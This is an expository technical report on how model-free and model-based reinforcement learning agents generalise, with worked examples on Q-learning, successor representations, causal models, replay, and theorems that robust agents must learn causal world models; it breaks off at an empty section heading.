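# Learning a causal model or learning action values: how sequential decision-making agents generalise

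## Two ways of learning to act, and three kinds of generalisation

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how agents learn by trial and error. An agent takes an action, receives a reward and meets a new situation, and over many rounds it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. There are two families of methods. A *model-free* agent learns directly how good each action is, or simply which action to take, without estimating how its environment changes from one moment to the next. A *model-based* agent learns how the environment responds to actions and uses that knowledge to choose actions or to train a policy. Either kind can learn to act perfectly well if nothing changes between training and use, but their performance differs when something does change, such as the goal, the layout of a building or the weight of a load.

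### The decision problem

Both families work on the same kind of problem, the *Markov decision process*. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) illustrates it with a shop whose manager decides every day whether to restock. The *state* s is the morning stock, either empty or full. The *action* a is to order or not. The *transition probability* P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the shop opens tomorrow with stock s′, given today's stock and order. The *reward* R(s, a) is the average profit for a given stock and order, on a scale where a good day earns 1 and a bad day 0. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later profits count. With γ = 0.9, a profit of 1 is worth 0.9 today if it comes tomorrow and 0.81 if it comes the day after.

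The Markov assumption is that what happens tomorrow depends only on today's stock and today's order. If last week's deliveries still mattered, the state would have to include them. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the agent aims to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. The *action value*, or Q-value, Q(s, a) is the discounted total the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on.

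### Learning the values directly

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, is the standard model-free method. The agent keeps a table with one number for each pair of state and action, four numbers in the shop, and changes one of them after each day's trading:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the profit the agent has just received and s′ is the stock it finds the next morning. The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available then, so that term is the agent's current estimate of how well it can do from s′ onwards. The bracket measures the gap between the day's result and the old estimate, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that gap to add to the old estimate. Suppose the entry for "empty, no order" is 6, the day brings a profit of 1, the shop opens full the next morning, and the higher entry for a full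 shop is 7. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3, the gap is 1.3, and the entry moves to 6.13.

In a finite process, the table converges on the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks α at a suitable rate. When there are too many states to list, a neural network replaces the table. Neither version uses P in its update. The agent uses s′ once, to look up a value, and keeps no record of how often s led to it.

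### Learning the dynamics and planning

A model-based agent keeps that record. In a small problem, it can learn by counting. It estimates P(s′ | s, a) as the number of times that taking a in s led to s′, divided by the number of times it took a in s. It estimates R(s, a) as the average profit after taking a in s. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identifies these frequencies as the maximum likelihood estimate, the model under which the agent's experience was most probable. The survey's example is R-MAX, an algorithm that treats every insufficiently tried combination of state and action as if it gave the highest possible reward, which leads the agent to try it until the counts are large enough to trust.

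Suppose a program that does this takes over the shop's ordering. On 100 mornings it finds the shop empty and orders nothing, and after 82 of them the shop opens full the next day, so it estimates P(full | empty, no order) as 0.82. Both this pattern and the profits are counterintuitive. In Bareinboim and colleagues' numbers, ordering nothing for an empty shop or ordering more for a full one earns 0.82 a day on average, while the opposite choice in each case, which looks more sensible, earns 0.18.

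To turn the estimates into decisions the program solves the *Bellman optimality equation*:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation, averaged over the states that might follow. The program can find these values by setting them all to zero and repeatedly recalculating each one from this formula. The first pass gives 0.82 for the two good combinations and 0.18 for the two bad ones. The second adds 0.9 × 0.82 to each, giving about 1.56 and 0.92. The values eventually settle at 8.2 and 7.56, and the program needs no further days of trading to calculate them.

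Q-learning in the same shop would reach the same four numbers, given long enough. What differs is what the agent holds at the end. A planner stores rewards and transitions separately and can replace one and keep the other, whereas a Q-table stores only their blend. (The successor representation, a table of how often the agent can expect to visit each future state, sits in between.)

### Predicting and intervening

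A hidden operating error, present in the shop on nine days in ten, reverses which order is profitable. It also influences the human manager, who restocks an empty shop and leaves a full one alone on error days, and does the opposite on error-free days. The manager therefore chooses the unprofitable order every time, and profits only from price swings, on one day in ten.

A program that learned from the manager's books would therefore find an average profit of 0.1 after every combination of stock and order, and no reason to prefer any of them. Yet a program that ignores whatever influenced the manager's decisions and leaves an empty shop empty earns 0.82, although the state and action are the same as in the books. With γ = 0.9, the manager's policy is worth 1 in total and the best policy is worth 8.2.

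Causal inference has a notation for the difference. P(y | x) is the probability of y among cases where X happened to be x. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when somebody sets X to x from outside, which is an *intervention*. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of sailors and scurvy, where the health of sailors who chose to eat fruit is a different quantity from the health of a crew ordered to eat it. A causal model contains an equation for each variable, and do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the shop, this cuts the link from the error to the order. The error is a *confounder*, a variable that influences both an action and its outcome. A *predictive* model only needs to get P(y | x) right, while a *causal* model must also get P(y | do(x)) right.

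More passive data does not close the gap. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any environment of this form, there is another that produces identical passive records but responds differently to intervention. For example, a shop that made a profit on one day in ten by chance, regardless of what anybody ordered, would have the same profit figures in its books. Modelling the problem as a Markov decision process does not help either, because the definition requires transition probabilities but does not specify whether they come from observation or intervention. Both tables satisfy the Markov assumption, but only one leads to the best policy.

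An agent that explores for itself usually avoids this problem. If it picks its order by tossing a coin, the hidden error cannot have influenced the choice, so whatever follows "order" in its records is either caused by the order or due to chance. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) states this as a theorem: when the agent's control signal alone determines an action, independently of the other causes of the variable it sets, the action implements the do-operator exactly. A policy that responds to the state instead of choosing at random is also an intervention, which Deng and colleagues call "soft", because it replaces the manager's rule with the agent's own. Kori and Russo (2026) give the general condition in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*. A learned transition P(s′ | s, a) equals P(s′ | s, do(a)) if the actions are random or if no unmeasured variable affects both action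 and outcome once the state is known (and the data must include each action in each state). Otherwise, the learned transition is "only a predictive conditional".

That condition can fail even for an agent's own records. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) considers systems in which several language-model components pass work to one another. Hidden factors can influence both a component's actions and later outcomes, so a model fitted to the system's logs may predict those logs accurately and still be wrong about what would happen if a component acted differently.

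None of this corresponds to the division between model-free and model-based methods. A Q-learner that chooses its own actions learns a causal quantity, the total effect of an action on future reward, without any model. A planner that counts transitions in another agent's logs does have an explicit model, but that model may be wrong about the effects of every action. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore keeps the Bellman equation but allows only interventional transition probabilities in it.

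### Two overworked labels

In recent titles, the word "causal" often refers to order in time rather than to interventions. Most current networks for text and video rely on *attention*, an operation in which each part of the input draws information from other parts. Attention is "causal" when the network computes each frame or word from only that one and earlier ones. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), which describes a simulator for self-driving cars, uses "causal masking" in this sense, and so does *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (2026) with its "frame-causal" encoder. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026) uses the word this way in its title, on the ground that the present state of the physical world depends only on the past. *BiWM* (2026) distinguishes causal from bidirectional video models by whether frames the model has already generated may still change.

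A causal mask prevents a network from using future inputs, which is a much weaker property than ensuring that it predicts the effects of interventions correctly. A barometer falls before a storm, so a network with a causal mask can learn to predict the storm from the needle. The mask would not prevent it from predicting fine weather because somebody has pushed the needle up.

"World model" also has several meanings. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds the term applied to models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. Kori and Russo object that the term conflates a predictor of what is likely to happen next, a representation that compresses what the agent observes, and a causal model of mechanisms. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define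 it narrowly as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities with bounded error, which excludes networks that only represent the current state. The most useful definition, which is close to theirs, is any learned model that predicts how the environment evolves. A transition model is the simplest kind. A world model in this sense may or may not be causal, and the question is especially pressing for a video model that has never received actions as input.

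### Task, procedural and domain generalisation

*Task generalisation* means succeeding when the goal or reward is new but the environment's dynamics stay the same. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot arm that has practised pushing an object and must now pick it up. In the shop example, the owner might start charging for storage.

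*Procedural generalisation* means succeeding on new layouts or appearances of an environment whose rules stay the same. For example, an agent trains on some mazes and then faces others in which walls still block movement and coins still give reward. Anand and colleagues draw training and test mazes from the same distribution, so the difficulty depends on how many mazes the agent has trained on relative to how much the mazes vary.

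*Domain generalisation* means succeeding after the environment's mechanisms or distributions have changed, for example when an object is heavier or gravity is weaker. Deng and colleagues treat such changes as interventions on the data-generating process, which ties this kind of generalisation to causal knowledge more closely than the others. Suppose new staff correct the shop's operating error. The sensible rule now earns 0.9 a day and the program's perverse one 0.1. Neither a Q-table nor a table of transition counts has an entry for the error, so neither agent can work out the new policy from being told that the error is gone. A model helps here only if it represents the part of the environment that changed.

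Richens and colleagues make a related point about variables inside the state. If the shop also records a queue at the till and a gap on the shelf at the same moment, a transition table can predict both after any order without representing whether the queue caused the gap or the gap caused the queue. The missing information doesn't matter for new goals under the old dynamics, but it does matter once somebody changes the dynamics by opening a second till. Richens and colleagues conclude that domain generalisation requires strictly more knowledge than task generalisation.

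The border between procedural and domain generalisation depends partly on how the state is described. If the state is just a grid position, a new maze has new transition probabilities and counts as a changed environment. If the state includes the walls around the agent, the transition rules in the new maze are the same as before.

### Where the families overlap

Few working agents belong to only one family. Q-learning agents built on neural networks commonly store past transitions in a *replay* memory and rerun the update on samples from it. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019) argues that this already amounts to planning, in the sense of using more computation, but no more data, to improve behaviour. The memory serves as a model that covers only what has happened to the agent. Hybrid agents go further and train a policy or value function on experience simulated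 by a learned model. Anand and colleagues add that learning a model can help just by improving a network's internal representation, and *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, discusses "implicit" methods that learn the model and the planning together, end to end.

MuZero, a game-playing agent from DeepMind, is the hardest to classify. It is model-based because it searches ahead through a learned model, but that model learns to predict only rewards, values and the moves that the search will favour, and need not reproduce the board or the screen. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) provides a theory of such models. It defines two models as *value-equivalent*, for a given set of policies and value functions, if one step of the Bellman calculation gives the same result with either. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) reports that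 a simplified version of MuZero's training loss is an upper bound on the loss that defines a form of value equivalence.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the trade-off in using such a model, which can be right about values and wrong about the world. In the shop example, an empty shop and a full one are both worth 8.2 under the best policy, so the second term of the Bellman equation is 0.9 × 8.2 whatever the transition probabilities are. A model that is completely wrong about restocking would still be value-equivalent for that value function. The storage charge would expose the error, because a full shop and an empty one would no longer be worth the same. Adding policies and value functions to the set rules out more models, until in the limit only the true dynamics remain.

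The name of an agent's method therefore doesn't establish what its policy encodes, or whether that knowledge is causal or only predictive. An agent trained without a model may still hold an implicit world model that others can recover from it. Comparing the two approaches requires evidence on three questions. What knowledge carries over when the goal, the layout or the mechanisms change? How much interaction, memory and computation does that knowledge require? Under which conditions, such as hidden confounders or expensive trials, does one approach work better than the other?

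## What carries over when rewards, transitions or correlations change

In a simple example, a building has a hall and two rooms. From the hall, Left leads to room L and Right leads to room R. Room L's only exit leads to chest A, worth 10, and room R's only exit leads to chest B, worth 4. Opening a chest ends the round, and rewards are not discounted (γ = 1), so Left is worth 10 and Right is worth 4.

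Four agents learn this building by walking through it. A Q-learner learns four action values: 10 for Left and 4 for Right in the hall, 10 for the exit of room L, and 4 for the exit of room R. A planner with a transition model records where each action leads and what each chest holds. An agent with a causal model has one equation that determines the room from its choice in the hall and another that determines the chest from the room. The fourth agent uses a successor representation.

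Then something changes, and each agent learns about the change only from inside the rooms. The experimenter repeatedly places the agent in a room, and it walks to the chest until its estimates for that room are correct. The experimenter then checks how the agent values Left and Right when it is back in the hall, before it has taken a step. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) adapted this design from experiments with people and animals into a test for artificial agents.

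### Counting future visits

Peter Dayan introduced the successor representation in 1993. It is a table M in which the entry M(s, s′) is the number of times the agent can expect to visit s′ if it starts in s and follows its current policy, with later visits discounted. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, give the formulas that connect it to transitions and values:

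M = (I − γT)^(-1)

V = Mr

T(s, s′) is the probability that the policy takes the agent from s to s′ in one step, I is the identity matrix, r lists the reward in each state and V lists the resulting values. The inverse is a compact way of writing the sum I + γT + γ²T² + …, whose terms describe where the agent is now, after one step, after two steps and so on. For an agent that goes left in the hall, the sum stops after three terms:

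| Starting from | Hall | Room L | Room R | Chest A | Chest B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Room L | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Room R | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chest A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chest B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying the hall's row by the rewards (0, 0, 0, 10, 4) gives 10. (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, start counting at the next state, so their formula is T(I − γT)^(-1).)

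To compare actions, the agent needs a separate row for each one. The row for Left has a 1 under the hall, room L and chest A, and the row for Right has a 1 under the hall, room R and chest B. The agent can learn such rows without estimating T. It uses an update like that of Q-learning, with a count of visits in place of the reward:

M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α [ 1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·) ]

Here 1ₛ is a row with a 1 in the column for s and zeros elsewhere. Each step changes only the row for the situation the agent has just left, which causes the method's main weakness.

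### Change 1: a chest loses its value

Suppose the contents of chest A fall from 10 to 2. The Q-learner's value for the exit of room L drops to 2, but its value for Left in the hall stays at 10, because Q-learning updates a value only when the agent takes that action. When the agent is back in the hall, it goes left and collects 2.

The agent with the successor representation replaces one number in r. The row for Left still correctly predicts a visit to chest A, so Left is now worth 2 and Right 4, and the agent goes right. The planner and the causal agent also replace one number, recalculate and get the same values. Carvalho and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a local change in the environment alters a model in one place but alters the value of every state from which the agent would have reached that place.

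Russek and colleagues simulated a larger version, in which an agent wandered through a maze and was then repeatedly placed directly at a newly rewarded spot. An agent with a successor representation took the shortest path to the reward on the first test. An agent with ordinary learned values had no information about how to get there, even when it could look one step ahead.

The successor representation does not handle every change of reward, however, because its counts depend on the old policy. Suppose room R also has a side door, leading to a third chest that was empty during training. The agent learned to ignore that door, so the row for Right has a 0 under the third chest. If somebody now puts 20 in that chest and shows the agent, the successor-representation agent still values Right at only 4 and goes left for 10. The planner takes a maximum over both doors and values Right at 20. Russek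 and colleagues built a maze with this kind of reward change, and their successor-representation agent failed in it.

### Change 2: the exits trade places

In the next case, chest A is worth 10 again, there is no side door, and the exits are swapped, so that room L leads to chest B and room R to chest A. Left is now worth 4 and Right is worth 10. The Q-learner learns the new values of both exits, but its values in the hall are still 10 for Left and 4 for Right.

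This time the successor representation fails too. The agent has corrected the rows for the two rooms, but the hall's row for Left still predicts a visit to chest A. Multiplying by the unchanged rewards gives 10 and 4 again. The planner replaces two transitions and recalculates to get the correct values, 4 and 10. The causal agent gets the same answer by replacing the equation that determines the chest.

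In a building this small, both stale agents could choose correctly by looking one step ahead, since they could read off the corrected values of the rooms. On longer paths, one step is not enough. In Russek and colleagues' version of the test, a barrier blocks a corridor and the agent learns about it only from the adjacent square. The successor-representation agent still headed for the barrier from its starting position, even though it could look one step ahead. A variant that stored T and recalculated M before each decision found the detour. But that variant has to learn a transition model, and it would still miss the side chest, because T includes the old policy's choices.

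An agent with a transition model can also fail to adapt if it uses the model badly. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) compared three table-based planners that learned a grid world equally well. The researchers then lowered a reward and let the planners detect the change only from nearby. A planner that recalculated the values of randomly chosen states found the new best policy. One that recalculated only the value of its current state did not, because it never updated the rest of the grid. The third planner, whose model predicted two steps ahead, also failed because the state it predicted depended on the action its old policy took in between.

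### Change 3: the lamp and the lever

In another building, a lever lights a lamp and, a few seconds later, opens a door to a chest with a reward of 10. The lever is stiff, and pulling it subtracts 3 from the agent's reward. The agent has never touched the lever, but it has watched other people on 100 occasions. They pulled the lever on 50 of them, and the lamp lit and the door opened every time. On the other 50, nobody pulled it and nothing happened. Someone then installs a switch that lights the lamp directly, and pressing it subtracts 1 from the agent's reward.

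A model fitted to these records can predict perfectly that the door will open when the lamp is lit. If the agent knows that the switch lights the lamp, it uses this model to calculate a value of 10 − 1 = 9 for the switch and 10 − 3 = 7 for the lever, so it presses the switch. The lamp lights but the door stays shut, and the agent loses 1.

The causal model has two equations, lamp = lever and door = lever. Pressing the switch is the intervention do(lamp = on), which overrides only the first equation. Nobody has pulled the lever, so the door stays shut. Pressing the switch is worth −1 and pulling the lever is worth 7.

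Adding the lever's position to the state does not fix the fitted model, because the records contain no case in which the lamp was lit and nobody had pulled the lever. A table of counts would have no entries for that case, and a neural network would have to extrapolate. The records would be identical in a building where a light sensor opened the door. The equations there would be lamp = lever and door = lamp, and the switch really would be worth 9. The causal model succeeds because its equations match the wiring, which the agent could not have worked out from these records alone. Pressing the switch once would have shown which of the two buildings the agent was in.

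The results for all three changes are below, with values given for Left then Right in changes 1 and 2, and for switch then lever in change 3.

| Learner | Change 1 (correct: 2, 4) | Change 2 (correct: 4, 10) | Change 3 (correct: −1, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-table | 10, 4: stale | 10, 4: stale | No entry for the switch |
| Successor representation | 2, 4: correct | 10, 4: stale | No row for the switch |
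| Transition model, fitted to watched data in change 3 | 2, 4: correct | 4, 10: correct | 9, 7: wrong |
| Causal model | 2, 4: correct | 4, 10: correct | −1, 7: correct |

A Q-table or successor representation would make the same error as the fitted transition model if it reused the value of situations with a lit lamp.

### Reusing old policies for new rewards

The successor representation needs a column for every state, which is impractical in a large environment. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the columns with a short list of features φ, such as the numbers of coins and gems the agent picks up. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, r = φ · w, where the weights w work like prices. The agent learns the *successor features* ψ(s, a), the discounted total of each feature it can expect after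 taking action a and then following a given policy. The action value under that policy is

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

When the rewards change, the agent only has to learn the new reward weights, w, and multiply them by its successor features, ψ, to get the new action values. It learns ψ with updates like those in Q-learning, so the method is model-free.

This gives the value of an old policy under new prices, but not yet a new policy. *Generalised policy improvement* supplies one. The agent keeps successor features ψ₁, …, ψₙ for n old policies and picks the action

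argmax over a of [ max over i of ψᵢ(s, a) · w ]

Suppose the agent in the building with the side door had once trained on a task where the third chest was valuable, and had kept the features of the policy it learned there. With 20 in the chest, Right is worth 4 under the policy that ignores the side door, but 20 under the older policy. The maximum is 20, so the agent goes right.

Barreto and colleagues prove that if the stored values are exact, the resulting policy does at least as well on the new task as every old policy. They also bound how far it can fall short of the best possible policy. If the old policies were optimal for their own tasks, the shortfall is at most

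2/(1 − γ) × (largest size of φ) × (distance from w to the nearest old task's weights)

With γ = 0.9, the first factor is 20, so the guarantee is informative only if the agent has already solved a very similar task.

In one experiment, the values of three kinds of object in a four-room environment changed every 20,000 steps. The method earned more than twice the average return of a rival method that also reused old policies, and the rival earned about twice as much as plain Q-learning. In another, a simulated robot arm that trained on 4 of 12 target positions also improved on the other 8. But the agent in the four rooms stored a new set of features after every task. To limit memory use, Barreto and colleagues suggest adding a set only when the new task is far from all the old ones.

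Successor features are still tied to the policies that produced them. Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a single stored set of them, without a library of policies, on a grid where the goal moved to a different corner every 100 episodes. The agent averaged 34.5 steps per episode, compared with 99.5 for a Q-learner, but it returned to random exploration each time the goal moved and then relearned its features. In another run, with a constant exploration rate, it learned the way to the first corner but ran out of time when the goal moved to the next.

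A further restriction is that the reward must be linear in the features. If a buyer pays only for a coin and a gem together, separate prices for coins and gems cannot express the reward. Barreto and colleagues point out that any reward becomes linear if it is included as a feature, but this helps only if the designer anticipated that reward. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) stresses that the approximation of action values is good only when the reward can be decomposed linearly.

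Changed transitions are harder to handle because ψ depends on both the dynamics and the policy. *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (2021) treats successor features from an old environment as noisy measurements of those in the new one, so the agent starts with an estimate that it must still correct.

If an agent's rewards come in a few fixed types, such as food and water, it doesn't need successor features. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) learns a separate value function for each type and adds them up, weighted by current needs. In a 6 × 6 grid with three types of reward, this takes 3 × 36 = 108 numbers, whereas a successor representation takes 36² = 1,296. The sum is exact only for a fixed policy, so this method also depends on the behaviour that produced the values.

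### Repairing a Q-table by replay

A Q-learner with a replay memory can also correct the hall's values without going back there. After change 1, the memory still contains the step "hall, Left, no reward, room L", and each replay of it moves the value of Left towards room L's current value of 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of Left goes from 10 to 9.2, then 8.56, and falls below 4 on the 14th replay, after which the agent goes right. Replay also corrects the hall's values after change 2, because the stored steps from the hall into the rooms are still accurate.

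Replay requires memory for the stored steps and computation between decisions. Each replayed step passes a change in value back by only one state, so a path of twenty rooms needs at least twenty replays, and far more if the agent samples steps at random. Russek and colleagues found that a Q-learner passed all three of their maze tests (new reward, blocked corridor, and a better reward off the usual route) with enough replay, but failed all three without it. An agent that used replay to update a successor representation instead also passed all three with enough replay, and could still handle the new reward when replay was scarce.

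Replay cannot supply steps that the agent never took. In *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) prove when this matters in deterministic environments with a known reward function. They compare two ways of using the agent's data to narrow down the possible action values. The first rules out every model that contradicts the data and keeps the optimal values of the rest. The second keeps all values that satisfy the Bellman equation on the observed steps. The first never leaves more candidates than the second, and sometimes leaves fewer. If any action in any state could lead to any state, as in a tabular model, both leave the same candidates, and a learned model adds nothing to replay.

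A model has the advantage in a *factored* environment, where the state consists of several variables and each depends on only a few others. Young and colleagues trained networks on tiny mazes with one wall, plus a few steps from mazes with two walls, all of them on the path to the goal. A Q-learning network with replay chose wrong moves in some squares of the two-wall mazes. A network trained on steps generated by a learned model chose correctly, because the model had learned that a move depends only on the agent's position and whether a wall is in the way. In an open grid without this structure, the learned model did worse than replay as the grid grew.

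### When memories go out of date

The repair in the hall relied on correct estimates for room L, but replay can distort those too. Suppose the memory contains 90 old visits to chest A worth 10 and 10 new ones worth 2. Uniform replay pulls the value of room L towards the average, 9.2, so Left still looks best. That changes only when the average falls below 4, which requires more than 270 new visits, or over three quarters of the total.

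Many model-based agents struggle to adapt when rewards change because they train their models on stored experience. Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn a neural world model from images. In a simulated arm task with two targets, they cut the reward at the better target from 4 to 1 and let the agents observe the change only near that target. Neither agent adapted. When DreamerV2 kept all its stored experience, its model continued to overestimate the changed reward. When they cleared that experience at the change, the model learned the new reward but forgot the rewards elsewhere, a failure known as *catastrophic forgetting*.

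Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, delete old memories only when they are near new ones. In the building, memories of new visits to chest A would replace those of old visits, while memories of the hall would remain. This substantially improved adaptation in both PlaNet and DreamerV2. The agent has to learn which states are close together. In these experiments it learned this from random movement at the start of training, which may not reach enough of a more complex environment.

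A change in gravity or motor strength makes memories stale everywhere at once. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much weight old data should then get in the simplest case, estimating a single number:

weight on old data = (σ²/n_new) / (d² + σ²/n_old + σ²/n_new)

Here d is the size of the change, σ² is the variance of the noise, and n_old and n_new are the numbers of old and new observations. With 90 old observations, 10 new ones and no change, the old data get a weight of 0.9, their share of the total. A change equal to the noise's standard deviation (d = σ) cuts the weight to 0.09.

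The size of the change also mattered in experiments with DreamerV3, a later agent in the same series. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, doubled gravity for a simulated walker. An agent that kept all its memories levelled off at an average return of 256, while one that kept only the latest 10,000 steps reached 459. When gravity rose by only half, the agent that kept everything recovered to about 900, while forgetting limited the other to about 716.

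Whether the change lasts also matters. When Yang and colleagues permanently halved the strength of the walker's motors, using only recent memories raised the return from 177 to 323. When the motors alternated between full and half strength, using only recent memories lowered it from 481 to 290, because the discarded memories kept becoming accurate again. An agent that kept a varied sample of past memories scored 387 and 484 in these two conditions. When nothing changed, it scored 816, compared with 936 for an agent that kept everything.

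## Proofs that agents which generalise must have learned a model

A planner with the right model can adapt to a new reward, a new route or a new switch, but this doesn't prove that an agent needs a model to adapt. A Q-learner with enough replay also found the better chest, and a large neural network might succeed by exploiting some other regularity. Four theorems published between 2024 and 2026 apply to agents that do well across many goals or many changed environments. Each proves that an outsider could reconstruct a model of the environment from such an agent's choices alone, so the agent must contain that information, however it was trained.

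### Reading a causal model off an agent's decisions

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies an agent that makes a single decision. The decision and some of the variables around it determine a *utility*, the number the agent tries to maximise on average. *Local interventions* then change the environment. A local intervention alters a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as fixing its value, adding a constant or turning every yes into a no. A *mixture* applies one of several local interventions at random, with set probabilities. The agent knows what the change is but gets no practice in the changed environment.

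Suppose an agent forecasts every morning whether a machine will jam or run, and earns 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one. It sees neither the machine nor a thermometer. Half of all days are cold, and the machine jams with probability 0.7 on cold days and 0.1 on warm ones, because cold thickens its oil. In a second workshop the records look the same, but there the temperature depends on the machine, which jams at random on 40% of days and tends to warm the room when it runs.

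Now somebody chills the room with an air conditioner. In the first workshop, "jam" is the better forecast, with probability 0.7 of being right. In the second, the air conditioner has no effect on the machine, so "run" is better, with probability 0.6 of being right. An agent that forecasts well in the chilled room needs some information about the direction of causation, which the records alone don't contain.

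The proof turns this into a measurement. An experimenter in the first workshop chills the room with probability q and otherwise forces the machine to run. The agent knows q, but not which of the two has happened. If p is the unknown probability of a jam in a chilled room, "jam" earns pq on average and "run" earns (1 − p)q + (1 − q). These are equal when

p = 1/(2q)

The experimenter tries many values of q to find where the agent's forecast flips. An optimal agent flips at q = 5/7, which gives p = 0.7. The experimenter then warms the room instead, forcing a jam the rest of the time, and finds a flip at q = 5/9, so in a warm room the machine runs with probability 0.9 and jams with probability 0.1. Since the two jam probabilities differ, temperature must influence the machine. In the second workshop, chilling and warming would give the same flip point.

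The experimenter needs to know the list of variables and how the utility depends on them, but never has to look at the thermometer or the machine.

The same method works further upstream. Suppose that switching off the heating makes the room cold with some unknown probability c. The experimenter switches it off with probability q, forces the machine to run otherwise, and finds a flip at q = 0.862, so the machine jams with probability 0.58. That probability must equal 0.7c + 0.1(1 − c), which gives c = 0.8. The AI Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* describes the intuition as an induction in which an agent that controls its utility despite disturbances must know what causes the utility, then what causes those causes, and so on.

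Richens and Everitt prove in general that an agent's optimal decisions under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable upstream of its utility, including variables that the agent cannot observe. The theorem excludes tasks in which one policy is best in every environment, since an agent can succeed at those without knowing anything about its environment. There are also rare exceptions, such as a variable that changes only the spread of the utility and not its average, because no optimal decision depends on such a variable. If the parameters of an environment are drawn from any smooth distribution, the probability of an exception is zero.

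Real agents make mistakes, so a second version of the theorem allows some *regret*, meaning the average utility lost compared with the best decision. In the first workshop, an agent allowed to lose up to 0.1 could flip anywhere between q = 0.64 and q = 0.79, so the experimenter's estimate of p would fall between 0.64 and 0.78. For small regrets, the error grows in proportion to the regret. The procedure may miss weak causal links, but it never adds a link that isn't there.

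To test this, Richens and Everitt generated 1,000 random environments, each with a choice between two decisions and two hidden variables, one of which influenced the other. A program then tried to infer the direction of influence from the decisions alone. When the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the program was right in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The procedure therefore tolerates fairly poor agents. However, the agents were simulated by calculating the better decision and sometimes replacing it with the worse one, so the experiment doesn't show how often training produces agents this robust.

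The converse is easier to prove. Given a causal model that includes every common cause, an agent can calculate the best decision after any local intervention, and after changes that make a variable respond to different causes. This holds for any utility that depends on the modelled variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the regret is at most proportional to the error. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) extends this result to sequences of decisions in which the agent sees only part of the state and may not know what has changed. Its planner maintains a joint probability distribution over the current state and the possible changes. The value function remains piecewise linear and convex, a property that standard planning algorithms for such problems rely on.

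### When decisions change the environment

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision doesn't influence any of the variables that affect its utility. Forecasting and ordinary classification satisfy this assumption. Predicting a jam, for example, doesn't cause one. The shop manager's order violates it, because the order changes tomorrow's stock. Decisions have this kind of effect in nearly all of reinforcement learning, so the 2024 theorem does not strictly apply to the sequential decision-making agents that matter most in this report. Richens and Everitt expected that the assumption, which mainly simplifies their proofs, could be dropped.

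In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove that agents which adapt to such changes must have learned the causal model, even when their actions affect the environment. They also identify conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the full model and work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

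*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, a workshop paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan from earlier the same year, gives a procedure for recovering the model that starts with the variables that directly affect utility and works upstream, using flip points as before. The jam probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1 come from the paper's worked example. Another example is an agent that controls a sprinkler. It is rewarded when the grass is wet and penalised for using water, and the month affects the chance of rain.

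This version requires the outsider to know in advance, among other things, which variables the decision directly affects and with what probabilities. In the garden, the outsider must already know how rain and the sprinkler wet the grass to recover how likely rain is in each month. In the shop, an order directly affects tomorrow's stock, so the workshop procedure would assume knowledge of the transition probabilities that a model-based agent has to learn. A theorem about goals fills this gap in a different way.

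### Reading transition probabilities off a choice of goals

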